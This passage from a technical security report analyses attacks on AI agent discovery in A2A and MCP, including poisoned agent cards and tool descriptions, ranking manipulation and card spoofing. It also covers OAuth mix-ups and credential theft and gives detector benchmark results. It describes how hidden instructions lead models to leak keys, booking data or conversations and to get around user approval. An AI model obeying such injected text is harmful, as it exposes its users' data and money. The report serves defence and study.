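Every check also adds software that can be attacked, and two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles support this objection. Economy of mechanism means keeping protection code small and simple, because ordinary use rarely exposes its errors. Least common mechanism means minimizing the components that all users share and depend on. A gateway that checks a thousand companies' calls violates this principle, since one flaw in it could expose them all.

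The payments example shows how a check can backfire. Suppose the admission check is a language model that reads all ten cards and has the same four powers as the host agent. The count goes back to 40, because B's text can now reach every power through the checker. If the checker has none of these powers and only compares each card's domain with a list, the count stays at 8. An attacker might still find a bug in the comparison, but that code would be only a few lines long and have no access to money.

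Operating systems already use this kind of narrow layer. Programs reach files and devices through system calls, which restrict the form of each request. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends similarly narrow interfaces for an agent's file writes, network access, commands and credentials. In Manadhata and Wing's terms, an extra layer is worthwhile if it removes more from the weighted total than its own methods, channels and data add, and whoever proposes the layer has to show this for the particular design.

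### When the conclusion follows

The conclusion that coupling widens a host agent's attack surface depends on three conditions. Someone outside the company's control must be able to change the text, addresses or code that discovery delivers. The host agent must hold a valuable power when it uses that material, or be able to obtain one because of it. Any check between the material and the use of that power must be one the outsider can influence. The claim that separating the steps would shrink the attack surface also requires the new checks to remove more exposure than they add.

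A host agent that queries an open registry, has standing permission to pay invoices and calls the top result meets the first three conditions. It very probably meets the fourth, since a short approved list would remove most of the paths and add very little code. A host agent with agent A's full card saved in its settings does not meet the first condition for its choice of agent. A host agent that only looks up public weather data largely fails to meet the second. If the company issues a single-use ticket for agent A and €4,800, the third condition no longer holds for the payment, but the host agent can still delete records.

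The answer can also change partway through a task. A host agent might read ten cards while it has no powers, then receive a payment credential several steps later. From then on it meets the second condition, and B's card may still be in its context.

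## Descriptions that influence an agent before anything is called

Agent B's owner can interfere with the €4,800 payment without receiving a request. The host agent's code copies the text of B's card into the model's context, where that text can affect the choice of agent and any later call.

Tool descriptions are often copied into the model's context before there is a task. *MCP*, a demonstration on the security blog Embrace The Red, shows this in Anthropic's desktop application. Every time the application starts, it reads its settings file, launches the MCP servers listed there and requests their tool definitions. It then inserts those definitions into the system prompt (the standing instructions the model gets before the user's first message), so whoever writes a tool's description writes part of that prompt.

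Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes the same process under A2A, in a simulated hotel booking. The host agent downloads and stores the cards of all the remote agents it knows, including one with an attacker's instructions in its description. A user later asks for a room and supplies a name, travel dates and payment card details. The host builds a prompt from its own instructions, the user's request, every stored agent card and a list of tools, one of which can send data to any web address. The model then plans to send the whole booking to the attacker's address before delegating the job to the hotel agent. Keysight, which sells a product that simulates the attack, gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack can happen but not how often it would succeed.

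Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar (2026) studied card poisoning in a controlled testbed and compared ways to detect it. According to a summary by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, manipulated cards in these experiments redirected host agents to addresses the attacker controlled.

A hostile description can contain a command, praise agent B so that the model ranks it above agent A, or claim a skill that B lacks. These methods need different defenses, because a filter can search for commands, but praise looks like advertising and a false claim may be ordinary text.

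### Injected commands

The first widely discussed cases came from MCP in April 2025. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the name "tool poisoning" for instructions that an attacker hides in a tool's description, where the model reads them but the user normally doesn't see them. Invariant Labs listed Anthropic, OpenAI, the automation service Zapier and the code editor Cursor among the providers and clients it considered susceptible. Downes's *MCP Security Notification* (2025) highlights the example in which a local MCP server gets the model to extract private keys and send them to an attacker's email address.

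MCP's main safeguard is that the application can ask the user for approval before it calls a tool. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that a hostile description takes effect earlier, when the application loads the list of tools. The security company named this "line jumping".

A hostile tool's description can lead the model to do damage without calling the tool, so the user never gets to refuse it. Trail of Bits calls this a complete bypass of human approval, which is only partly right. If the model does the damage through the company's email tool, the application can still ask the user to approve the email.

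The effect can also come much later. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a tool whose instructions stay dormant until the user types a common phrase. The model then sends the entire conversation to the attacker's server. A developer who briefly tests the tool without typing the phrase would see nothing wrong.

In July 2025 Trail of Bits released a wrapper that sits between an application and its MCP servers. According to the company's *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), the wrapper scans descriptions for injected instructions and saves the first version it sees of each description. Saving that version guards against later changes, but it doesn't help if the first version was already malicious.

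All these 2025 cases are demonstrations on models and applications that have since changed. They show how the attack works but are weak evidence of how often it would succeed today.

### Ranking claims

An attacker can also get their agent chosen through wording alone. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, changed sample A2A code so that a model chose among agent cards. They added a near-copy of a flight-booking agent's card that pointed to a different address, then gave GPT-4o and Gemini Pro 106 requests to book flights. None of the changes they tested in the card was a command.

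When the copy had a name three times as long, the models chose the card with the shorter name 96.7% of the time. When the copy contained the same description three times, which added no information about what the agent could do, they chose the copy 89.6% of the time. All the other choices went to a general coordinating agent, so the models never chose the card with the single description.

The models also responded to tone, choosing a positive description over a negative one in about 98% of cases. No real provider would publish a negative description of itself, so that figure overstates what an attacker could gain. In a fairer test, with two descriptions closer in tone, the models chose the more positive one 84% of the time. Qiao and colleagues compared only a few texts, and part of the effect may come from quirks of one text or its place in the list. Both models are now old, so the exact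 percentages probably don't apply to current ones.

A real attacker would not know which other cards the host agent sees. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) assumes an attacker with no access to the target agent, its instructions or its users' requests. The attacker sets up a stand-in agent, collects public tool descriptions to compete against, and writes many versions of the same request. They revise the hostile description until the stand-in picks it reliably, while keeping it as natural as an honest one. If the description also works on other agents, a human reviewer would see little that looks suspicious.

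*ToolFlood* (2026) cites a limit that Shi and colleagues reported for ToolHijacker, an earlier attack of this kind. ToolHijacker can succeed less often when the stand-in model differs from the target in its architecture or safety training. ToolFlood avoids the problem by attacking an earlier step. When the catalog is large, a system usually searches it first and shows the model only a shortlist. An attacker who fills the shortlist keeps the model from seeing the genuine tools, whichever model the system uses. In the payments example, the model can't choose agent A if it never receives A's card.

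### False capabilities and copied cards

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks on a system built from the A2A project's official sample code, with versions for travel, healthcare and finance. Two of the attacks involve the Agent Card.

In "capability cloaking", a remote agent has a harmless card but its software does something else. The attack succeeded in every trial, meaning that the system never detected the mismatch. The score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. The disguise was crude, since the cloaked agent's prompt instructed it to label its output as fabricated and to inflate all numbers by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Still, the 100% success rate mainly shows that the sample code has no component that compares an agent's behavior with its card. Inspecting the card could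 not have caught the attack either, because the card's text was harmless.

The other attack, "AgentCard spoofing", places near-copies of a genuine card in the registry and is counted as successful whenever the model doesn't pick the original. With ten copies, it succeeded about 82% of the time, averaged over five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4). Random choice among k copies and one original would miss the original k ÷ (k + 1) of the time, or about 91% with ten copies, so on average the models did better than chance. The table compares the measured rates with random choice, and its first three rows come from a separate test of how the number of copies affects the result.

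| Near-copies | Measured attack success | Expected from a random pick |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |
| 10 (main experiment) | about 82% | 91% |

The models therefore did roughly as well as someone choosing blindly. One of the two selection prompts gave them little reason to do better, since it asked only for a card that could do the task, and every copy could. (The other prompt listed security checks, including on signatures and encryption certificates, which a model can't verify by reading text.)

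The way the copies were made also makes it hard to estimate harm from the figure. Li, Chu and colleagues publish nine methods for making them. One replaces a letter in the agent's name with a Cyrillic lookalike, another raises the version number by one, and only one changes the main address. The other eight would still send the task to the genuine agent's address or, at worst, make the call fail. A real attacker would change the address as well. The test shows that a model reading card text can't reliably tell an original from a copy, so something outside the text has to link the card to its owner.

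The same two attacks succeeded in 98% and 100% of trials on ANP, where agents also discover one another. The researchers couldn't run them on LangGraph, a framework for building agents, because it has no automatic discovery.

### What 310 public cards contain

All of the cards so far came from researchers, but the 310 public cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues collected show what real providers publish. The team took their 36.1 million domains from the March 2026 index of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and kept only unique cards that passed a format check.

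A separate search suggests that the format check excluded many cards. In *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, Lane (2026) looked at 22,341 hosts from a catalog of API providers. Only 65 providers had a card, and just ten of those cards passed all of Lane's checks. Ten is probably too low, because Lane treats the field "supportedInterfaces" as a mistake although version 1.0 requires it, but malformed cards are clearly common. A host agent that copies whatever it receives into a model's context might read them anyway, so the 310 valid cards don't cover all the text that could reach a model.

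Two annotators independently labeled each of the 310 cards as benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.804 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). All ten disagreements were between benign and suspicious, and the annotators settled them by discussion. The final labels were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious.

The malicious card belongs to a cryptocurrency analysis agent called Einstein, at emc2ai.io. Its description includes claims of 94.7% accuracy and unmatched features, along with the statement that "Einstein should be the top recommendation" for agents of its kind. A human reader might take this ranking claim for clumsy advertising. It does not tell the model to leak data or misuse a tool.

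Public cards with plainly hostile text were therefore very rare in early 2026. They may become more common if more host agents start reading cards, since attackers gain little from poisoning cards that few agents read. The labels also describe only the text of a card. If agent B's card promised to pay invoices by bank transfer and B kept the money, both annotators would have labeled the card benign.

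### A validator for agent cards

The same study introduces SecCard, a validator meant to run before a card can influence a host agent. Its first layer checks that the eight required fields are present and discards malformed cards.

Next, the software checks the text against fixed rules. It replaces lookalike characters with ordinary letters, then searches for seven kinds of warning sign, including commands, superlatives, hidden characters, suspicious addresses and skills that don't match the agent's description. Each sign adds to a score. A total below 3 is classed as benign, 3 to 7 as suspicious, and 8 or more as malicious. The rules don't use a language model, so instructions injected into the text can't override them. But they also don't take the text's meaning into account, and the Einstein card was rated only suspicious.

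A separate language model acts as a judge alongside the rules. It has no tools or memory, so an attacker who fools it gains only a wrong verdict. That may still be enough if the host agent admits every card the judge passes.

The judge receives less of the card than the host agent might. SecCard gives the judge the name, description, provider, addresses and skills, and cuts this text off after 6 kilobytes. That limit was enough for over 95% of the public cards. An attacker could put instructions beyond the cutoff, or in the optional plain-language description of a login method. To prevent this, the host agent should pass its own model only the text that the judge received.

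Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort hostile cards into ten classes. To test detection, they made ten altered versions of each of 60 benign public cards, one per class. The last two columns show the shares of altered cards caught by GPT-5.5 and by the worst of nine judge models.

| Aim | Attack class | What the attacker does | GPT-5.5 | Worst judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sway the choice | Indirect injection | Adds commands for the host agent's model | 100% | 52% |
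| Sway the choice | Ranking manipulation | Adds exaggerated or unsupported praise | 100% | 17% |
| Sway the choice | Evaluator manipulation | Addresses the validator and asks for a good verdict | 97% | 20% |
| Misstate abilities | Skill deception | Lists skills that differ from what the agent does | 98% | 13% |
| Misstate abilities | Skill chaining | Lists harmless skills that are dangerous together | 98% | 25% |
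| Misstate abilities | Out-of-context skills | Adds skills foreign to the agent's stated purpose | 95% | 18% |
| Avoid detection | Unicode tricks | Disguises text with lookalike characters | 100% | 43% |
| Avoid detection | Context pollution | Buries commands in irrelevant text | 92% | 48% |
| Avoid detection | URL pivot | Points to a deceptive address | 93% | 53% |
| Avoid detection | Metadata gaps | Leaves fields incomplete or contradictory | 97% | 27% |

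As the judge, GPT-5.5 scored 98% on skill deception, but the researchers had altered the cards it caught to look deceptive in some way. It could not have caught a false claim that reads exactly like a true one, because only the provider's behavior would show that the claim was false.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 260 hostile cards from scratch, set in healthcare, law, finance and business translation, that varied in subtlety and attacker skill. The next table gives results on all three collections. Recall is the share of untrustworthy cards that a judge caught, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cards it wrongly flagged. For the altered and synthetic cards, rating a malicious card as merely suspicious didn't count as catching it. The synthetic collection has no benign cards and so no FPR.

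| Judge | Public cards: recall | Public cards: FPR | Altered cards: recall | Altered cards: FPR | Synthetic cards: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% |
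| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

The choice of judge makes a large difference. The three small open models at the bottom flagged nearly all the untrustworthy public cards but missed many of the altered and synthetic ones. Phi-4 caught all 28 untrustworthy public cards partly because it flagged almost half of everything else. The study scores only the judge, not the fixed rules or the complete validator, and it doesn't specify how to combine the verdicts of the judge and the rules.

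### Why a third of the alarms are false

GPT-5.5's results on the public cards look good until one counts the alarms. The 27 suspicious cards and the malicious one make 28 untrustworthy cards, against 282 benign ones:

- Correct alarms: 0.893 × 28 = 25
- False alarms: 0.050 × 282 ≈ 14
- Share of alarms that are false: 14 ÷ (25 + 14) ≈ 36%

A low false-positive rate still produces many false alarms here because benign cards outnumber untrustworthy ones ten to one. The share of alarms that are false grows as untrustworthy cards become rarer. At the same rates, a registry of 1,000 cards with ten untrustworthy ones would produce about 9 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so roughly 85% would be false.

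Some of the 14 false alarms may not be clear mistakes. The annotators first disagreed about ten cards on the border between benign and suspicious, and a judge raises a false alarm if it flags a borderline card that they finally labeled benign. At a small company, a person could read the 39 cards in an afternoon. An agent that has to choose a partner within seconds can't wait for that, so it would reject some honest providers or let suspicious cards through.

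Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.5 (2, alongside 23 correct ones) but missed more untrustworthy cards (5, compared with 3). Which judge is better depends on what the agent can do. If it can pay invoices, a few extra rejections are probably better than a missed untrustworthy card.

The study's headline result, 97.0% recall with 1.7% false positives, comes from the altered cards and is probably too optimistic. The 1.7% is one of 60 benign cards, and those 60 seem to have been unusually easy to classify. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 25.9% of all the benign public cards, which would be about 15 in a random sample of 60, but it flagged only 3 of these. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 9, compared with an expected 27 or so. Gaps that large are unlikely to arise by chance, so GPT-5.5's 5.0% false positive rate on the full set of public cards is the safer figure.

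Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also didn't connect the cards to a working host agent, so they can't say how many of the missed cards would have changed what it did. They didn't test attackers who keep rewriting a card until a particular judge accepts it, which *Spoofing the Toolbox* suggests would be a natural next step.

### Is this ordinary prompt injection?

Much of this could be prompt injection delivered by a new route. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about LLM security, treated tool poisoning as a form of prompt injection in April 2025. In his account, models trust any text that sounds convincing enough, so the danger lies in combining powerful tools with untrusted input of any kind. Ferrag and colleagues list protocol exploits separately from prompt injection in their survey, but that doesn't prove the two are different problems.

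Test results partly support Willison. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) compares ways of getting hostile text into a multi-agent system. Poisoned tool descriptions succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 48% for poisoned documents and 44% for poisoned replies from outside services. On these figures, a description is no more persuasive than other text the model reads.

The objection is mostly right about injected commands, but it fits ranking claims less well. A description that repeats itself three times contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions will miss it. A false claim about an agent's skills isn't prompt injection, since it would deceive a careful human just as easily.

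Even for injected commands, more publishers can attack through agent cards than through replies. Agent B can inject text through its card as soon as it appears in the search results, but it must be called before it can inject text through a reply. If the host agent reads ten cards and calls one agent, ten publishers can reach the model through their cards and only one of them can also reach it through a reply.

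A stored card or tool description can also stay in the context longer than a poisoned web page. The page normally affects the task for which the agent opened it, while the stored text can be present for every task, including those unrelated to the agent that published it. Keysight's host agent had downloaded its cards before the user asked for anything, and the user had no reason to connect a leak of payment details with one of those cards.

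In other respects the timing favors the defender. A description is short and arrives at a known point, often before the model has any private data to leak. The company can check it once and reuse the result until the text changes. GPT-5.5 took about 4.5 seconds per card in the validator tests, which is acceptable at setup but would be slow for every document an agent opens during a task. The attacker also has to write the card in advance, without knowing which invoice the host agent will handle.

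The host agent may not need the text. An agent that summarizes web pages has to read those pages, but an agent that pays invoices can choose its payments agent from a fixed table and discard the free text of every card. The free text written by Agent B's owner would then never reach the model, although B's card would still contain addresses and login settings that the host agent's software might act on.

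## Lookups that run code or redirect credentials

Even if no free text from a card reaches the host agent's model, ordinary software still has to process the other values a lookup returns. It fetches addresses, opens login pages and starts programs, often before the model has chosen anything. An attacker who controls one of those values doesn't have to influence the model, so making the model resistant to prompt injection doesn't prevent the attack.

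### Log4Shell

The best-known lookup of this kind comes from outside AI, in Log4j, a library that many Java programs use to write log messages. From 2013, Log4j replaced certain expressions in those messages with values it looked up. One type of lookup used JNDI, a Java interface for finding objects by name, and the expression could specify which server to query.

Programs routinely log text from strangers, such as user names and search terms. In December 2021 it became public that this was enough for an attack:

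1. The attacker sends a program some text with a lookup expression that points to the attacker's server.
2. The program logs the text, and Log4j contacts the server.
3. The server answers with a reference to Java code stored elsewhere.
4. Java downloads that code and runs it with the program's privileges.

The flaw, known as Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228), received the maximum severity score of 10. Newer Java versions did not load remote code this way by default, but attackers could often get around that by misusing code already in the program. The lookup could also leak secrets without running any code, because an expression could insert a stored password or key into the name that Log4j looked up.

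Log4j didn't limit which servers a log message could make it contact, and older Java versions let the server's response supply code. The first patch, version 2.15.0, restricted lookups but left some configurations open to attack. Version 2.16.0 removed lookups from log messages and disabled JNDI by default.

An attacker could exploit Log4Shell with only a line of text, whereas most of the agent attacks below require someone to connect to a hostile server first. A host agent that automatically connects to whatever a registry returns loses that protection.

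### Starting a server to list its tools

An MCP server can run on somebody else's machine or on the user's own. A client starts a local server as a program and communicates with it through standard input and output ("stdio"). The client can't ask for the list of tools until the program is running. By then the program has the same privileges as the client, as Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns, and could already have copied or deleted files. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the "server/discover" request among the additions of July 2026, but only a running program can answer it, so the client must still start the program first.

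People install most software this way, and it is reasonably safe when the user has picked a program from a known publisher. The danger grows when somebody else can write the command that starts the server. In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* described several ways for an outsider to get a start command into MCP's official software kits, which then run it. Some AI frameworks let strangers enter a server's settings on a web page. In the code editor Windsurf, prompt injection caused a command to run without the user clicking anything. Nine of 11 MCP registries accepted a malicious test entry from OX, and OX ran commands on six live platforms. OX's figure of 200,000 vulnerable servers is an upper estimate, and it found about 7,000 servers publicly accessible.

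According to OX, Anthropic declined to change the design, saying that the behavior was expected, that the stdio model was a secure default, and that developers are responsible for sanitizing input. The Model Context Protocol's guidance similarly states that stdio "itself is not inherently vulnerable". The guidance requires any client with one-click setup to show the user the complete start command and get explicit approval before running it, but it only recommends a sandbox.

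Anthropic is right that a client has to run something to use a local server, and passing a stranger's text to a command line would be a flaw in any framework. But so many products make this mistake that a safer default would probably prevent more harm than advice does. OX suggests that the kits run only servers declared in a manifest, or only commands on an allowlist. An allowlist of commands may be easy to evade, though. One flaw OX lists is in Upsonic, an agent framework, where an attacker could get past the allowlist through the arguments to npm and npx, which can download and run other packages. The allowlist would have to cover the package and its version as well as the command that fetches it.

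### A planted instruction file

Coding agents read instruction files, often named AGENTS.md, from the folder where they start. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported a hostile one in the Downloads folder of a customer's machine. In *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, David (2026) writes that the file contained instructions to install a known malicious package. Forever says it stopped the agent before any code ran. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

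Forever also warns that just visiting a website can place such a file on a computer. The customer's case shows that somebody has tried the attack outside a laboratory, but it doesn't confirm that route, because Forever couldn't determine how the file got onto the computer.

The agents treated a file's location as evidence that their user had approved it, without checking who wrote the file. That assumption is reasonable for a project the user wrote, but poor for a folder where browsers save files.

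An instruction file can do lasting damage if it gets the agent to register a local MCP server in the client's settings. A client may start every listed server each time it opens, as the Embrace The Red demonstration showed for Anthropic's desktop application. The attacker's program would then run in later, unrelated sessions, even if the user had deleted the instruction file. To prevent this, the client could not let the agent change these settings, or could ask the user for approval whenever a start command is new or has changed.

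### What a client fetches before it can log in

Remote servers avoid the start command, but many of them require a login. MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user at another service without learning the user's password. The client often doesn't know in advance where the user should log in, so it asks the server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describe the sequence, in which the "authorization server" is the service that handles logins (the login server from here on):

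1. The client sends the MCP server a request without a credential. The server refuses it and can supply the address of a metadata document.
2. The client fetches that document, which lists one or more login servers.
3. The client picks a login server and fetches its metadata, which contains the addresses of its login page and its token endpoint.
4. The client opens the login page in the user's browser. Once the user has logged in and agreed, the login server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code.
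5. The client sends the code to the token endpoint, receives an access token and attaches it to later requests.

All of this happens during discovery, before any tool call. If the MCP server is hostile and runs its own login server, the attacker chooses all these addresses. A2A carries a similar risk because an agent card's security settings can point to a login service.

### A login address that ran commands

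The program mcp-remote lets applications built for local MCP servers use remote ones. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) showed that a hostile server could use the login page's address to run commands on the user's computer. The user only had to add the server to the application's settings and restart the application. When mcp-remote connected, it fetched the server's metadata and passed the login address to a helper package named "open". On Windows, the helper built a command for PowerShell, the system's command interpreter, which executed instructions contained in the address without involving the model.

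The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, has a severity score of 9.6 and affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs but had little control over their inputs. Even if the server was not malicious, an attacker on the same local network could replace its replies if the user connected without encryption.

mcp-remote accepted the server's word that the value was a web address, and then let that value reach a command interpreter. Checking the first point alone isn't enough, as a nearly identical flaw in the coding agent OpenCode showed. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026), that attack used an ordinary HTTPS address, so a test for HTTPS would have let it through. Updating the "open" package closed the hole. MCP's guidance now requires clients both to reject dangerous types of address and to open the rest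 without a command interpreter.

OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, fixed the flaw in September 2026 but didn't publish an advisory. It considers servers that a user configures to be outside its trust boundary. That position is defensible for a local server, because the user has already agreed to run its code, but a user who adds a remote server has agreed only to exchange data with it. The remote server's owner can also change later, and the user may never find out.

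### Requests to internal addresses

Fetching an address can cause harm even if the client handles the reply perfectly. Suppose the accounts department's host agent runs inside the company network and connects to an MCP server offered by agent B's owner. The server gives the address of the company's internal accounting system as the location of its login metadata, so the host agent sends a request there. The company's firewall would have blocked the same request from B, but it allows this one because it comes from inside the network. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery.

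MCP's guidance lists three places where a hostile server can insert such an address: its first refusal, its list of login servers, and the login server's metadata. Likely targets include databases, administration pages and a cloud provider's metadata service, which can give credentials to programs running on the provider's machines.

The reply goes to the host agent, so the attacker, B's owner, learns its content only if the client leaks some of it, for example in an error message. Many cloud metadata services can also reject a plain request of this kind. But the client also posts data to the token endpoint, and a post to an internal service may change something there.

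The best defenses do more than check individual addresses. A client can require HTTPS and block private address ranges, but a harmless-looking address may redirect to an internal one, and a domain may point to a public machine during the check and to an internal machine a moment later. MCP's guidance therefore suggests checking every redirect and sending these requests through a proxy that can't reach internal systems. Most of these measures are recommendations, while the firm requirement is that clients running on a server "consider" the risk and adopt suitable protections.

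Some implementers have left login discovery unprotected. ToolHive, a program for running MCP servers, isolates each server in its own container, but Miggo's *Security Advisory* found that it performed login discovery outside the container. A hostile remote server could therefore make the machine running ToolHive fetch internal addresses. CraftedSignal describes a similar omission in the mcp-security framework (CVE-2026-45609).

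### Credentials that go to the wrong party

The simplest way to steal a credential through discovery is to supply a fake login page. B's server can return metadata that points to a login server B's owner controls, with a page that looks like the company's own. If an employee types a password there, B's owner gets it. The metadata can be consistent, so no protocol check will fail. A list of approved login servers would help, and so would a passkey, because it works only on the domain where the user created it.

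B's server can also name agent A's real login server as its own. The employee then logs in on the real page, and the client sends the resulting token to B. If that token also works at A, B's owner can use it to order payments. Since June 2025, MCP has required clients to state which server a token is for, so that the login server can issue a token for B that A will reject. This works only if the login server supports the feature, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges, and if A checks the tokens it receives.

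Other attacks mix honest and hostile addresses. *On the Security of Modern Single Sign-On Protocols* (Mladenov, Mainka and Schwenk, 2015) describes one such attack, called "malicious endpoints", on OpenID Connect, which adds user identity to OAuth. The attacker's metadata lists an honest login page and the attacker's token endpoint. The user logs in at the honest page, and the client then sends the one-time code and its client secret to the attacker. The paper also shows that hostile metadata could cause requests to internal systems and inject code on the client side. Several problems with login discovery in MCP were therefore known nine years before the protocol existed.

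Fett, Küsters and Schmitz found the related mix-up attack while analyzing OAuth mathematically, in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (2016). It exploits a client that deals with several login servers, one of them hostile. In the payments example it could go like this:

1. An employee connects the host agent to B's server, which names B's own login server. The client notes that it is logging in there.
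2. B's login page immediately forwards the browser to A's login page. The employee recognizes the page and logs in, or is still logged in from earlier.
3. A's login server sends a one-time code back to the client.
4. The client still believes it is dealing with B, so it sends the code to B's token endpoint.
5. B's owner exchanges the code at A's login server for a token that works at A.

The last step works only if the client has no secret of its own at A's login server, which is normal for desktop applications. PKCE, which MCP requires, doesn't help here. It ties each code to a fresh secret held only by the client, but the client sends B that secret along with the code. Stating which server the token is for doesn't help either, because B's page writes the request that reaches A's login server.

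Mix-ups are a particular concern for MCP. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* points out that one MCP client may talk to many servers, each with a different login server that the client discovers at run time. Each server an agent adds increases the chance that one of them is hostile.

### What MCP's rules fix

MCP has revised its login rules repeatedly since its launch. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, counts five stages:

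| Version | Main change to logins | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rules | Everything |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1, with default login addresses on the MCP server | A token for one server might work at another |
| June 2025 | Servers publish metadata naming their login server; clients state which server a token is for | The client must decide whether to trust the named login server |
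| November 2025 | A client can identify itself by a web address that the login server fetches | Login servers now fetch addresses that outsiders supply |
| July 2026 | Clients check which login server sent a response and keep each login server's credentials separate | Login servers don't have to identify themselves |

The June 2025 MCP revision shows that a security improvement can also widen the attack surface. According to Descope, it removed the default login addresses and made the metadata document mandatory. Companies could then use one central login server for many MCP servers, which is usually safer than having each server handle logins itself. But clients also had to follow one more address written by a stranger.

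The July 2026 revision deals with mix-ups using the remedy that Fett and colleagues had proposed. Under the change set out in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026), the login server includes its name, the issuer, in its response, and the client compares this with the name it recorded at the start. In the payments example, the response would name A's login server while the client expected B's, so the client would have to stop before sending the code. The same comparison would catch the malicious endpoints attack. MCP separately requires the issuer named in a metadata document to match the address the client fetched it from, so B can't publish metadata under A's name.

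The comparison can fail when a response contains no issuer, because the client rejects such a response only if the login server's metadata states that one will be included. In a mix-up, the client checks the metadata of B's login server, and B's owner can omit that statement. The comparison then protects the client only if A's login server includes its issuer in the response. MCP only recommends this so far, though according to the specification a future revision is expected to require it. Until then, a careful company could refuse to connect its agents to any login server that doesn't include its issuer.

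The July rules also require clients to store credentials separately for each issuer and never reuse them at another login server. If an MCP server switches to a new login server, the client must create a new registration there. The new login server therefore doesn't receive the old one's credentials, although the client may still send the user there to log in.

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July revision moves enforcement from the protocol to developers. That is a fair description of the removal of sessions, which is Kale's main subject. For login discovery the revision added firm duties for clients, but several important decisions do remain with implementers:

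- Logins are optional, so an MCP server may accept requests from anyone.
- The client chooses among the login servers that a server lists, and MCP doesn't require it to have an approved list.
- When a server refuses a request, it can state which permissions the client needs, and the client must treat that statement as authoritative for the request. The specification recommends asking for no more than necessary, but the client has to work out what that is.
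- Login servers that fetch a client's web address face the same risk of internal requests as clients do, and MCP only recommends that they consider it.

These rules don't cover local servers. The specification advises local servers to take their credentials from the environment, which means from values that the client or the user's system supplies when the program starts. If the accounts department starts a hostile local server and passes it the key to the department's bank connection, the server has that key before the host agent has discovered any of its tools.

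## Names, identity and the link between the agent found and the agent called

The €4,800 request can reach agent B even with an approved list and sound login rules. Suppose an administrator has approved agent A for payments. When the invoice arrives, the host agent's code looks up "Payments" in its own table of agents and uses whatever connection it finds there. If that entry now leads to B, B gets the invoice, although the administrator approved A and nobody skipped a check.

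A binding is a verifiable link showing that the agent called is the one that was found and approved. Separating discovery from execution makes bindings more important, because each step has to pass a reference to the agent to the next step, where it may resolve to a different agent.

### Four meanings of "identity"

An agent's identity can mean at least four things, and each can change while the others stay the same.

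| | Example for agent A | Who can change it | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display name | Payments | Whoever publishes the card | Very little, since any publisher can use the same name |
| Stable identifier | agent-0017, in the company's own records | The company | Two steps refer to the same record |
| Network address | pay.example.com/a2a/v1 | The card's publisher and whoever controls the domain | The request goes to the same place, whoever runs it now |
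| Cryptographic identity | A public key | A's operator, by switching to a new key | The other party holds the matching private key |

An A2A card must contain a human-readable name, but Kumar (2026) points out in *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems* that it has no field for a stable identifier. The protocol doesn't require names to be unique and has no rule for what a host agent should do when two agents share one. A host agent can make up for this by assigning its own identifier to each agent it admits. An identifier that an agent gives itself is not much better than a name, because another agent can copy it.

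An agent's address may come from another lookup. Under IETF's *Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)*, a draft protocol, the client starts with a domain name and reads the agent's address from a record in the domain name system. Whoever controls that record can change the address without changing the domain name. This makes it easier for an honest operator to move the agent, but it also lets an attacker who takes over the domain redirect clients to another address.

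### Two agents called "Payments"

Kumar's study, published in September 2026, examines open-source software in which an agent's display name determines where a request goes. An attack needs five conditions. For the payments example, suppose that the company has also admitted agent B, but only to look up exchange rates:

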